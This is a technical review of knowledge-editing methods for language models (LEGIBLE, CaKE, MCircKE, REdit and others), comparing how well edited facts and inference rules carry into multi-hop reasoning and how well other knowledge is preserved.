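The model generates the descriptions from a template for the relation, and LEGIBLE needs no multi-hop training questions. The descriptions have to be noun phrases. An early version used phrases such as "the continent where s is located", which also pulled the word "located" towards the new entity. On some longer questions, the model then answered "located".

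Shi sets t to the earliest layer from which blocking attention to the bridge leaves at least 90% of the correct answers intact. Reading ends at this layer, which is 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 in Llama-3-8B and 26 in Qwen3-8B. The bridge has to be ready by the start of the window, but when Shi matched the activations there, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge drifted away again, to a distance of 0.56 by layer 24, and accuracy was 57% to 59%. Matching at layer 24 reduced that distance to 0.16. It also changes the earlier layers, because training adjusts them to produce the right result at layer 24.

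### Results and side effects

The main test used the 213 bridge questions, in which the new object is never the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with locality scores in the last two columns.

| Method | Bridge questions | Neighbouring facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
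| AlphaEdit | 53% | 98% | 99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The model combined edited facts more often than it did the original ones. The same was true of Llama-3-8B (62% vs. 51%) and Qwen3-8B (63% vs. 52%). Under Shi's stricter marking rule, LEGIBLE still scored higher on Qwen2.5-7B than the unedited model did (50% vs. 35%). Accuracy was still 69% on the questions that contained none of the training phrases, so the result does not depend on repeating them.

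LEGIBLE preserved other facts better than the other fine-tuning methods, but it still lost a third of the neighbouring facts in Qwen2.5-7B and more than half in Llama-3-8B. In a smaller development test, protecting thirty neighbouring subjects during training instead of three raised retention from 64% to 80%. AlphaEdit did much less damage, but it answered only 9% of questions in which the edited fact was the second hop, compared with 82% for LEGIBLE.

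In RippleEdits, Compositionality I questions continue from the new object to another fact. With Qwen2.5-7B, LEGIBLE answered 63% of them correctly and CaKE 31%. CaKE did slightly better on Compositionality II, where the new object is the answer, with 96% against LEGIBLE's 92%. With Qwen3-8B, CaKE answered all the Compositionality II questions correctly and LEGIBLE 76%, but this set had only 33 questions.

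The two-hop curse persisted in a larger model. On the bridge questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 38% after fine-tuning, 42% after CaKE and 78% after LEGIBLE, compared with 61% for its original facts. LEGIBLE preserved 56% of the neighbouring facts and 78% of the unrelated ones, so the damage was no smaller than in the smaller model.

Shi also used a test from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The test links fictional people to real things, such as the bridge where someone works, and then asks which city the bridge is in. Here a single LoRA had to store 20 facts. Llama-3-8B answered 17% of the questions after fine-tuning and 49% after LEGIBLE. It answered 67% when the question named the real thing, such as the bridge.

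Most of the other tests applied one edit at a time and reset the model afterwards, and the main results cover only two-hop questions. It is therefore not known how well LEGIBLE would work after thousands of edits, or on chains that need several bridges in sequence.

### Missing practice or a badly written fact

Yao and colleagues hold that a model has to practise reasoning with a new fact before it can use it. Shi holds that the model can already reason with the fact once the bridge has the right form. The bridge questions distinguish the two views because their answer is never the text that the edit trained the model to produce. If the model lacked practice, CaKE should clearly beat plain fine-tuning on these questions. It scored 3 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B, 4 points higher on Llama-3-8B and 1 point higher on Qwen3-8B. In another method, the model wrote its own multi-hop questions about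 the new object and trained on the answers it gave with the fact in its context. This raised fine-tuning's scores by 4 to 8 points, but all three models still scored lower than they did on the original facts.

Shi ran a more direct causal test. In models edited with fine-tuning, CaKE and similar methods, Shi replaced only the activation at the bridge with the unedited model's representation of the new entity. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Using the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. In the reverse test, Shi put the old entity back into the bridge in models edited with LEGIBLE, and accuracy dropped from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model. Each swap left the weights unchanged, so the form of the bridge explains most of the difference between these methods.

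Another experiment kept LEGIBLE's layer, descriptions and weight but changed the target. Across the three models, accuracy on the bridge questions was 22% to 23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output the new object's name, and 25% to 27% when it was the vector with which the name enters the first layer. Both results are below plain fine-tuning, even though both vectors represent the right name. Accuracy depends on the target being a vector that the middle layers normally produce for that entity.

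The claim that the reasoning is intact is still too strong. Even the unedited models answered only 57% to 68% of the questions when Shi put the ideal representation into the bridge, although they knew 86% to 91% of the second facts when asked directly. The two measurements may be scored slightly differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the second hop often fails for reasons other than a poor bridge representation.

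Experiments on small models trained from scratch point to a second kind of failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the lower layers built the correct bridge even on questions the model got wrong. The upper layers had learned to output the second fact in response to a direct question, but not to use it as a step in a chain. Writing the bridge better would not have helped. The researchers got a large improvement by changing the training so that the model could reuse the same reasoning circuit for different forms of input.

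*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found a simpler remedy in experiments on synthetic data. The model learned the two sets of single facts and also learned to map each bridge entity to itself. It could then answer two-hop questions without training on any. Without this extra task, a model can learn the two sets of facts using unrelated features, so the second hop can't use the first hop's output. This is consistent with Shi's claim that the two hops need a common representation, but here the training data had to create it.

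The evidence favours Shi for the usual editing problem, where the new bridge is a familiar entity and the model already knows the next fact about it. CaKE's exercises help when the new object is the answer. Adding them to LEGIBLE on Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on the ordinary mix of two-hop questions from 83% to 87%, but lowered accuracy on the bridge questions from 71% to 64%.

Unfamiliar bridges are a harder case because LEGIBLE copies a representation that the model already has. The model's representation of the United Kingdom includes its capital, language and head of state. If an editor made Mathews a citizen of an invented country, "This is about" followed by the country's name would give the method little to copy. The fictional people in Shi's test were all linked to real things, so the test does not cover chains of two invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*,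 fine-tuned models could combine two invented facts only when the facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

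## Limiting the edit to the traced circuit

CaKE and LEGIBLE change the training data, but an editor can also choose which weights to train. If a model uses a small share of its components to get from Mathews to a capital, the editor could train those and freeze the rest. Training would then update the components that carry the new fact into the second hop, which ROME does not change, and the frozen weights would keep what they store about other people.

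### From a traced question to an edit

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* introduced MCircKE, a method that limits its edits to the traced circuit. The paper begins its case for the method by comparing two circuits in GPT-2 Large, one for a direct question about the language of Crytek, a game developer, and one for a two-hop question that reached Crytek through its game *Crysis 2*. The two-hop circuit had extra components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that tracing only the direct question would have missed.

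A second experiment corrupted the prompt, then restored attention heads one at a time. Only 54 of the 720 heads recovered at least 1% of the lost preference for the right bridge or the right answer. Fourteen mainly helped with the bridge, nine mainly with the answer, and 31 with both. The bridge heads tended to be in earlier layers than the answer heads (median layer 23 versus 31), but the two groups were only loosely separated.

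For Mathews, an edit with MCircKE would go as follows:

1. Join the original facts into one prompt, "The capital of the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews is", with the answer "Washington, D.C."
2. Have ChatGPT write a corrupted twin that keeps both relations but names someone else, such as Pelé.
3. Score every edge with EAP-IG and keep the K edges with the largest scores.
4. Freeze the model, add LoRA matrices to the modules on those edges, and train them on the statement that Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom.

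Each weight matrix W on the circuit becomes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and training changes only A and B. With r = 32, a matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large needs about 82,000 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million. Every matrix outside the circuit stays as it was.

The edit is restricted to certain modules, although the tracing scored the edges between modules. If a head is in the circuit because of its output to one MLP, training the head also changes its output to every other component that reads from it.

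### Results on four models

The table compares accuracy on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops and on single facts.

| Model | LoRA, multi-hop | CaKE, multi-hop | MCircKE, multi-hop | CaKE, single facts | MCircKE, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
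| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 35.4% | 46.2% | 84.5% | 87.9% |

MCircKE has the best multi-hop score on every model. Its lead over CaKE is 15 points on GPT-2 Large, 3 on GPT-J and 11 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen result needs some caution because ROME also beat CaKE on that model, scoring 39.0%. Yao and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model on different questions, and ROME never scored above 11% in their experiments.

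On GPT-2 Large, most of the gain came from two-hop questions, where MCircKE scored 67.9% and CaKE 37.0%. On four-hop questions their scores were almost the same, at 41.5% and 40.4%. Adding CaKE's exercises to MCircKE raised the four-hop score to 49.3% and single-fact accuracy to 73.2%, but lowered the two-hop score to 54.1%.

The two-hop score is surprisingly high for a model with 774 million parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, about nine times as large, completed only 54% of the unedited chains in Shi's bridge test. The score is probably high because many MQuAKE questions end in the new object, which makes them easier to answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* does not report a separate score for questions in which the new object is only a bridge. One result suggests that the bridge does change. After edits to the first hop, the new bridge entity's median logit-lens rank at the last layer rose from 1,072nd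 to 34th.

The tests for side effects cover only two general question sets, on which MCircKE changed the scores by 0.10% and 0.24%. They leave out the neighbouring facts that CaKE damaged in Shi's experiments.

### Tracing the question that the test will ask

MCircKE traces its circuit with a prompt built from the chain of facts in the benchmark case, and the benchmark then tests the same chain. In the Fernando Santos example, both the trace and the test are about the head of state of his country.

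The training text still contains only the edited fact, so the model is never trained on the answer to the multi-hop question. But choosing the weights requires knowing which question will be asked. CaKE and LoRA are run without this information, so the comparison favours MCircKE to an unknown degree. The scores show how well the method can repair a chain that the editor has chosen in advance. But an editor who changes Mathews's citizenship usually wants the capital, the official language and the head of state to change too, along with consequences nobody has thought of.

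A fairer test would be to trace the circuit for the question about the capital, edit it, and then ask about the language. If accuracy stayed high, knowing the test question in advance would matter little. If accuracy fell, the editor would need to trace a circuit for every consequence of the edit.

### What the ablation compares

To find out whether the circuit itself matters, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* repeated the edits on 1,000 MQuAKE cases in GPT-2 Large with different sets of trainable components:

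| Trained components | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| The traced circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| All edges | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges, same number | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The multi-hop figures for the circuit and for all edges nearly match the two-hop scores in the main results (67.9% and 39.4%), not the overall scores. The ablation therefore probably covers only two-hop questions, where MCircKE does best.

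The most informative comparison is with training only the MLPs. This taught the model almost as many single facts as training everything, but multi-hop accuracy was 13 points lower. That is expected if attention has to learn to carry the new fact.

The random control is harder to interpret. MCircKE kept 4,000 edges for GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads and 36 MLPs. That many edges have 8,000 ends, more than ten per component, so a random draw should reach nearly every head and MLP, and training on it should resemble training on all edges. Yet accuracy on single facts was 26% instead of 61%. Either the experiment restricted the random condition further, or the training went badly for another reason. In any case, a random set with the same number of edges as the circuit does not have the same number of trainable weights.

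Training on all edges also failed to teach the model 39% of the single facts, so the comparison may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline. CaKE's lead over LoRA had the same problem and shrank when Shi trained the LoRA baseline more carefully.

Circuit size affected long chains most. With 100 to 300 edges, GPT-2 Large still got about 62% of single facts right, but its four-hop accuracy fell to about 25%. Adding edges beyond 2,000 hardly helped.

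### Why tracing did not predict the best layer

There was already evidence against using a trace to choose where to edit. ROME's designers had chosen its layer partly from the average results of causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the new object before the edit and p* its probability afterwards, the success of an edit is

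(p* − p) / (1 − p)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5. The tracing effect at a layer is the share of the right answer's lost probability that comes back when one restores the MLP activations around that layer.

Edits generally did not succeed more at layers with large tracing effects, as they would if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

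Part of the explanation is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even on the task they designed to imitate it, in which the edit made the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

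The best layer to edit need not be the one where the model keeps a fact. One suggested explanation involves the residual stream. Tracing finds where the fact is present in the stream during a run, but an edit at an earlier or later layer can add something that outweighs it. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) likewise suggests that edits may add signals to a circuit without altering what it stores.

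*One Mask to Rule Them All* supports this view with an experiment on the weights that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. Applying its mask before editing, instead of afterwards, reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%. Edits to different facts therefore rely on some of the same weights, wherever the individual facts are stored.

MCircKE's ablation only partly answers this objection. Hase and colleagues tested whether a model would state a new fact, not whether it could reason with it, and an edit location that works for stating a fact may be useless for reasoning with it. The low multi-hop score for MLPs fits that explanation, but the random control fits less well. If almost any layer can take a new fact, training on random edges should have taught the model far more than 26% of the new facts.

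Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. A successful edit at a traced location is therefore weak evidence that the model performs the relevant computation there.

### Traced and random components in other experiments

In two experiments with stricter controls, tracing the circuit added little benefit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its answers to general science questions. They trained either the whole model, 800 weight matrices from a traced circuit, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training either set of 800 worked better than training the whole model, but the traced set had no substantial advantage over the random one.

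Chen and colleagues attribute this to circuits moving during training. A map of the original model omits some components that the model would learn to use, and freezing them hinders training. Accuracy improved substantially when they took the map from a fully trained model, but getting that map requires doing the full training first.

Attention changed much more than the MLPs. An outdated circuit map should therefore be less of a problem for methods that change stored facts, mostly in MLPs, than for MCircKE, which also relies on attention to carry the bridge entity. A single small edit may change a circuit less than ten epochs of training would, but the MCircKE experiments did not include retracing the circuit after the edit.

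In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) trained 30% of the weights in Llama-3.2-3B on 500 yes-or-no reading questions. The model reached 67.0% accuracy when EAP-IG chose the weights and 66.3% when they were chosen at random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the traced weights did 0.1 percentage points worse on average than random ones. Restricting the training did protect the model's general language ability. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 11.1 to 20.6 after full training, but only to 12.0 with the traced weights and 13.9 with the random ones. Seth and colleagues conclude that the protection came from freezing 70% of the model, regardless of which weights were frozen.

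Both experiments taught a model a skill from many examples, so they don't refute a result about single facts in chains. But they show that limiting which weights are trained can help even when the circuit map used to choose them contributes nothing. A convincing control for MCircKE would use random components with the same number and type of trainable weights, and tune the learning rate separately for each condition.

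The method used to choose the components may also affect how robust an edit is. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that some ways of choosing components led to much more robust edits than others. They expected edits to components that look up a fact to last better than edits to later components that extract it for the output. If only the extraction components are edited, the fact remains in the residual stream, and other components might still extract it. EAP-IG scores components by their effect on the output, so its circuits can include both kinds.

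*What Do the Circuits Mean?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) reports that circuits extracted from GPT-2 resisted new facts more than the rest of the model did. This is a difficulty for all methods that limit the edit to a traced circuit, although the circuits in the study served syntax and safety tasks, not recall of the edited facts.

Nobody knows in advance which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell which traced circuit is right. Comparing tracing methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store certain information before training the model on it. *LACUNA* tests methods for removing knowledge, but a similar model could show whether a traced circuit covers the right weights.

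### Paths made only of MLP weights

Zhai, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Aware Contrastive Knowledge Editing*, took the failure of causal tracing as a reason to stop choosing particular layers. They edit what they call critical transmission paths, which run through every layer. At each layer, a path contains one column of the MLP's first matrix and one row of its second. Its score for an edit is

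φ(τ) = Σ ∂L/∂θ, summed over the weights θ in path τ

where L is the loss on the new answer. They train the 15 highest-scoring paths. They also use the lowest-scoring path as a negative example, with an extra loss term that penalizes changes to the old answer when training alters that path instead.

Calling these "paths" overstates what the score measures. The score is a plain sum, so the best path is just the best column and the best row at each layer. Unlike an edge score, it does not measure whether what one layer writes reaches the next. The paths also leave out attention, and Zhai and colleagues did not test multi-hop questions.

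Their results depend heavily on the dataset. The table shows GPT-J after edits in batches of 100:

| Dataset and method | New fact | Reworded prompts | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, critical paths | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 100% | 96% | 28% |
| CounterFact, critical paths | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 100% | 96% | 75% |

On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the method preserved far more than AlphaEdit did but generalized somewhat less well. On CounterFact, it learned little beyond the exact prompts. Zhai and colleagues suggest this is because CounterFact inserts new knowledge for which the model has no well-developed paths. That explanation is not very convincing, because CounterFact replaces the object of an existing fact, so the model should already have a way to answer the question. If an edit fails on reworded prompts, it is also unlikely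 to work when a question requires a second hop.

### Strengthening the components that favour a correct step

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, applied a similar restriction to written reasoning, to improve a model's answers to school mathematics problems rather than insert a fact. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and looked for the token where the incorrect one went wrong. In one problem about absent pupils, the model reached the right answer if it continued "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" and a wrong one if it continued with "no".

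To find the components that favour the right token, they learned a number m between 0 and 1 for each attention component and MLP neuron, and multiplied its output by 1 + m. The search minimized

−(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λ Σ m

The second term keeps the number of selected components small. They then trained only those components to prefer the right token. The table gives accuracy on new problems, with and without the restriction:

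| Model | Before | Selected components | All components | LoRA on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

In Gemma-2-9B, training only 0.17% of the components was enough for the improvement. But lifting the restriction changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Finding the right token mattered more than restricting the edit. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which the two solutions differed, whether or not it decided the outcome, restricted training brought Gemma-2-2B to only 44.0% accuracy.

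The restriction made little difference to general knowledge either, with one exception. With the cruder choice of token, training all components lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on the trivia test TriviaQA by 4.0 points, while training only the selected ones lowered it by 0.4. Restricting the update may therefore be a useful precaution when the training examples are poor. The experiments didn't compare the selected components with a random selection of the same size, so they can't show whether the choice of components mattered.

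### A new circuit for every edit

MCircKE traces a circuit for each edited chain, which requires several backward passes and a carefully matched pair of prompts. The passes are practical for one question in a model of moderate size. Seth and colleagues needed 140 seconds to trace a whole task in a model with a billion parameters, and MCircKE uses only one pair of prompts per circuit. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues needed 2 to 3 seconds for a complete ZsRE edit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* warns that tracing could be too slow for real-time edits to extremely large models.

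The number of questions is a bigger problem. If each test question that RippleEdits attaches to an edit needed its own circuit, the editor would have to write all the questions and trace their circuits before making the edit.

Circuits may be similar enough to reuse. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large and found that pairs overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. It proposes storing typical circuits as starting points for later edits. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found similar stability when it used gradients to choose 10,000 LoRA parameters for a whole task. Ten examples recovered over 90% of the parameters that 100 examples selected, and the stored selection took less than 40 kilobytes. With a reusable circuit, editors would also not need to know the test question in advance, but nobody has yet reported MCircKE's accuracy with a circuit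 from a different chain.

A drawback of reuse is that edits sharing a circuit change the same weights. The MCircKE experiments applied one edit at a time, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* leaves open whether thousands of edits would interfere in the heads they share. After 3,000 consecutive CounterFact edits with the method of Zhai and colleagues, which chooses new paths for each edit, Llama 3 8B gave 94% of the new answers but kept only 2% of the facts that should not have changed.

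## Changing a rule of inference

The edits described so far give a model a new intermediate result but do not change how it draws conclusions. Lei and colleagues instead tried to edit a rule of inference, using a method called REdit that they presented at ICLR 2026.

### One rule in two subjects

REdit works on reasoning patterns, which are templates of premises and a goal with placeholders that any statement can fill. Modus tollens is the pattern "if A then B, and not B, so not A". It closely resembles the fallacy "if A then B, and not A, so not B". The table shows both patterns with a medical and a mathematical example.

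| Premises and goal | Medical question | Mathematical question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then B. Not B. Is A true? | If Ana has measles, she has a rash. She has no rash. Does she have measles? | If a number is divisible by 4, it is even. This number is not even. Is it divisible by 4? | False |
| If A then B. Not A. Is B true? | If Ana has measles, she has a rash. She does not have measles. Does she have a rash? | If a number is divisible by 4, it is even. This number is not divisible by 4. Is it even? | N/A |

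A model that answers "False" in the second row commits the fallacy. The number 6 is even but not divisible by 4, and people without measles can have rashes. An editor who trains the model to answer "N/A" about Ana's rash wants the answer about the number to change too. The answers in the first row must stay "False", even though those questions contain the same conditionals and also negate one part of them.

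An edit strong enough to carry over from examples about measles to examples about numbers may also damage the model's use of modus tollens. Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off between generality and locality. Strengthening the edit, for instance with a higher learning rate, tends to improve one score and lower the other.

### Rules that share a circuit

Lei and colleagues suspected that an edit to one pattern disturbs another when the two use the same parts of the model. They tested this in four steps:

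1. Score the model's edges by attribution on ten questions for each pattern, and keep the top 5% as the pattern's circuit.
2. Measure the distance between the circuits of each pair of patterns.
3. Edit the model on one pattern and measure how much its performance on the other changes, which they call interference.
4. Check whether interference falls as the distance grows.

One of their measures is the weighted Jaccard distance:

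d = 1 − Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

The sums run over all edges in either circuit, and w and w′ are an edge's scores in the two circuits. If every edge has the same weight, the fraction is the number of shared edges divided by the total number of distinct edges. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have 150 distinct edges, so the distance is 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. If they shared 80, it would be 1 − 80/120, or 0.33.

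A second measure, edit distance, divides Σ |w − w′| by the same denominator. Since |w − w′| is the larger score minus the smaller one, this gives the same number as the first measure and adds no independent evidence. The third, optimal transport, calculates the least movement of weight needed to turn one circuit's weights into the other's.

Circuits that were further apart interfered less. Lei and colleagues named this the Circuit-Interference Law and state in their abstract that interference is proportional to overlap. Their evidence is weaker than that, since it is a negative correlation between distance and interference. Proportionality would mean that doubling the overlap doubles the interference, and that patterns with no shared edges do not interfere at all. A correlation requires only a general tendency, which can have many exceptions.

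The circuits also depend on the corrupted prompts used to score the edges. Lei and colleagues made these prompts by asking about the first statement in the premises instead of the goal. They regard answering that question as simple fact-checking. In one of their examples, the premises say that an area has steep mountains if it has undergone uplift or erosion, and that a particular area has no steep mountains. The question is whether that area has undergone erosion. The corrupted version would ask about uplift, which requires the same inference and has the same answer. For inference patterns like this one, comparing the two prompts cancels much of the computation that the circuit is supposed to capture.

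Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent test in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, although they compared whole tasks instead of rules. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, then measured the damage to a different kind of task. They report more damage when the top 400 edges of the two tasks overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 small.

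Their figures for individual pairs in Llama-2-7B suggest the opposite. Training on one set of questions changed a translation score by 88% with an overlap of only 3.5%, while training on restaurant and business reviews changed a question-answering score by 0.6% with an overlap of 44.5%. If all the listed changes are losses, the correlation across the 24 pairs is about −0.3.

Li and colleagues also froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest. In all nine combinations, performance on the second task was then 2% to 84% better than after full training. Shared components may therefore cause some of the harm. But in the *CircuitKIT* experiments, freezing much of a model protected it regardless of which weights were frozen, and Li and colleagues compared their result only with full training.

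Distances between circuits can also be hard to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that disabling a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling an unrelated task's circuit. The circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. REdit compares edges, which are more specific than whole components, so these figures may not apply to it. But a measured distance between two rules could depend on the attribution method as much as on the rules.

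Language models may use much of the same machinery for different rules of logic. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of rule, including De Morgan's laws, in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The early layers mostly processed the stated facts, the middle layers the logical expression, and the late layers the question. This order held for one-step and two-step problems, and when the expression came before the facts. They analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so faulty rules might work differently. If a model processes a faulty rule in the same stages as the sound ones, an editor has to create a separate circuit for the faulty rule before changing it.

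### Separating the circuits before the edit

REdit tries to do exactly that. It first trains the model so that questions with the same pattern use similar circuits and questions with different patterns use different ones. For each pattern, it computes a vector w with one attribution score per edge and scales it to length 1. The contrastive loss is

L = −log [ exp(w·w⁺/τ) / (exp(w·w⁺/τ) + Σ exp(w·w⁻/τ)) ]

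The vector w⁺ comes from other questions with the same pattern, and each w⁻ comes from a different pattern. The temperature τ, which Lei and colleagues set to 1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the dot products. If w·w⁺ is 0.8 and there is only one other pattern, with a w·w⁻ of 0.6, the loss is 0.60. If training raises w·w⁺ to 0.9 and lowers w·w⁻ to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37.

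The model could reduce this loss by memorizing the pairs it is trained on. To discourage that, REdit uses a meta-learning loop modelled on an earlier method, Reptile. In each of 200 rounds, it takes two contrastive pairs and trains a separate copy of the model on each for five steps. It then moves the original weights towards the average of the two copies, so a change made in only one copy has half the effect of the same change made in both.

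Two protections limit the damage. The first penalizes changes in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence from a frozen copy, on questions it should keep answering correctly. The second weakens the part of each update that would change the model's loss on the pattern's own questions. If u is the update and g is the gradient of that loss, the new update is

u′ = u − ρ (u·g / g·g) g

For u = (4, 3) and g = (1, 0), setting ρ to 1 gives the update (0, 3), which leaves the loss unchanged, at least for small steps. Lei and colleagues set ρ to 0.5, which gives (2, 3) and only halves the unwanted part.

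The edit comes last and consists of ten steps of ordinary LoRA training on one question with the corrected answer. The reshaping before it takes much longer. Each round takes about a minute on four A100 GPUs, so 200 rounds take over three hours.

### Results at three levels of difficulty

The main tests use ContextHub, a benchmark that Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Disentangling Logic*. They generated 256 logical templates and had a language model fill each one with statements from 11 subject areas, such as health and geography. A twelfth version of each template uses meaningless strings, as in "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz". Each version has five variants, so every template has 60 questions.

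Lei and colleagues treated each template as a pattern and edited Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Generality, level 1 | Locality, level 1 | Generality, level 2 | Locality, level 2 | Generality, level 3 | Locality, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7 | – | 53.2 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
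| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 93.1 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 93.3 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

The locality scores presumably cover only questions the model answered correctly before the edit. They can't be plain accuracy on the other patterns, because the unedited model gets only about 61% of level 1 questions right.

At level 1, REdit beat LoRA by about 10 points on generality and 9 on locality. Its advantage shrank as the problems got harder. At level 3, it led AlphaEdit by 0.8 points on generality, less than the ±1.6 spread reported for its own score, and ROME had slightly better locality. After reshaping and editing, the model still got about a quarter of the level 1 and 45% of the level 3 questions wrong.

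The trade-off between generality and locality can be severe. BIMT, a method that encourages a network to form separate modules, reached 72.2% generality at level 1, close to REdit's score, but only 61.5% locality. Across a range of learning rates, REdit achieved better combinations of the two scores than editing the original model did.

At level 1, removing REdit's meta-learning loop or either of its protections lowered generality by about one point and locality by four to five points. At level 3, removing the second protection lowered generality from 55.0% to 50.9%, almost as low as LoRA's, and removing the first lowered it to 51.8%.

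Lei and colleagues also reshaped the model with only 20% to 80% of the patterns and tested it on the rest. The scores fell slightly as the share shrank but stayed above those of the model without reshaping. This is encouraging because an editor cannot prepare for every faulty rule in advance. But the 360 questions they report for level 1 use only six templates, so the splits at that level leave very few new patterns to test.

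The results on a second model, Gemma-3-1B, were similar. At level 1, REdit scored 70.8% on generality and 80.6% on locality, while AlphaEdit scored 69.4% and 76.3%. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The models also had to answer "True", "False" or "N/A" straight away, so the tests don't show whether the edits would affect a model that writes out its reasoning.

### How much of the gain comes from the edit

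Lei and colleagues found that reshaping alone, before any edit, made the model answer more questions correctly at all three levels, with the largest gain at level 1. They suggest that reshaping suppresses noisy circuits. Some of the difference between REdit and LoRA in the table may therefore be a general improvement that has little to do with the edited rule. It would be fairer to measure the effect of REdit's edits against the reshaped model's score.

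LoRA also trained for only ten steps on one question, while REdit had first spent 200 rounds on questions from several patterns. A useful control would give ordinary training the same questions and the same time. Another would remove only the contrastive loss from REdit, which none of the reported variants appears to do.

There is some direct evidence that separating circuits helps. After reshaping, pairs of circuits from the same pattern were easier to tell apart from pairs from different patterns, and edits carried over more within a pattern and less between patterns. This supports the proposed law better than the original correlation does, because the experimenters changed the distances. But the same training also changed the model's accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

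No other group appears to have published a replication. Anyone attempting one will have to check the released code, because two details of the method don't work as written. The outer learning rate is one millionth, which would move the weights only a millionth of the way towards the trained copies in each round, so the experiments presumably used an optimizer that rescales such steps. In the pseudocode, the second protection also projects the training gradient against itself, which would only halve every step. The equations describe the intended version.

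### A new answer or a new rule

Each ContextHub template fixes the correct answer, so all 60 of its questions share one label. REdit's high locality scores show that the model did not learn to give that label to every question, but it could have learned to match the question's form to a label without working out what follows from the premises.

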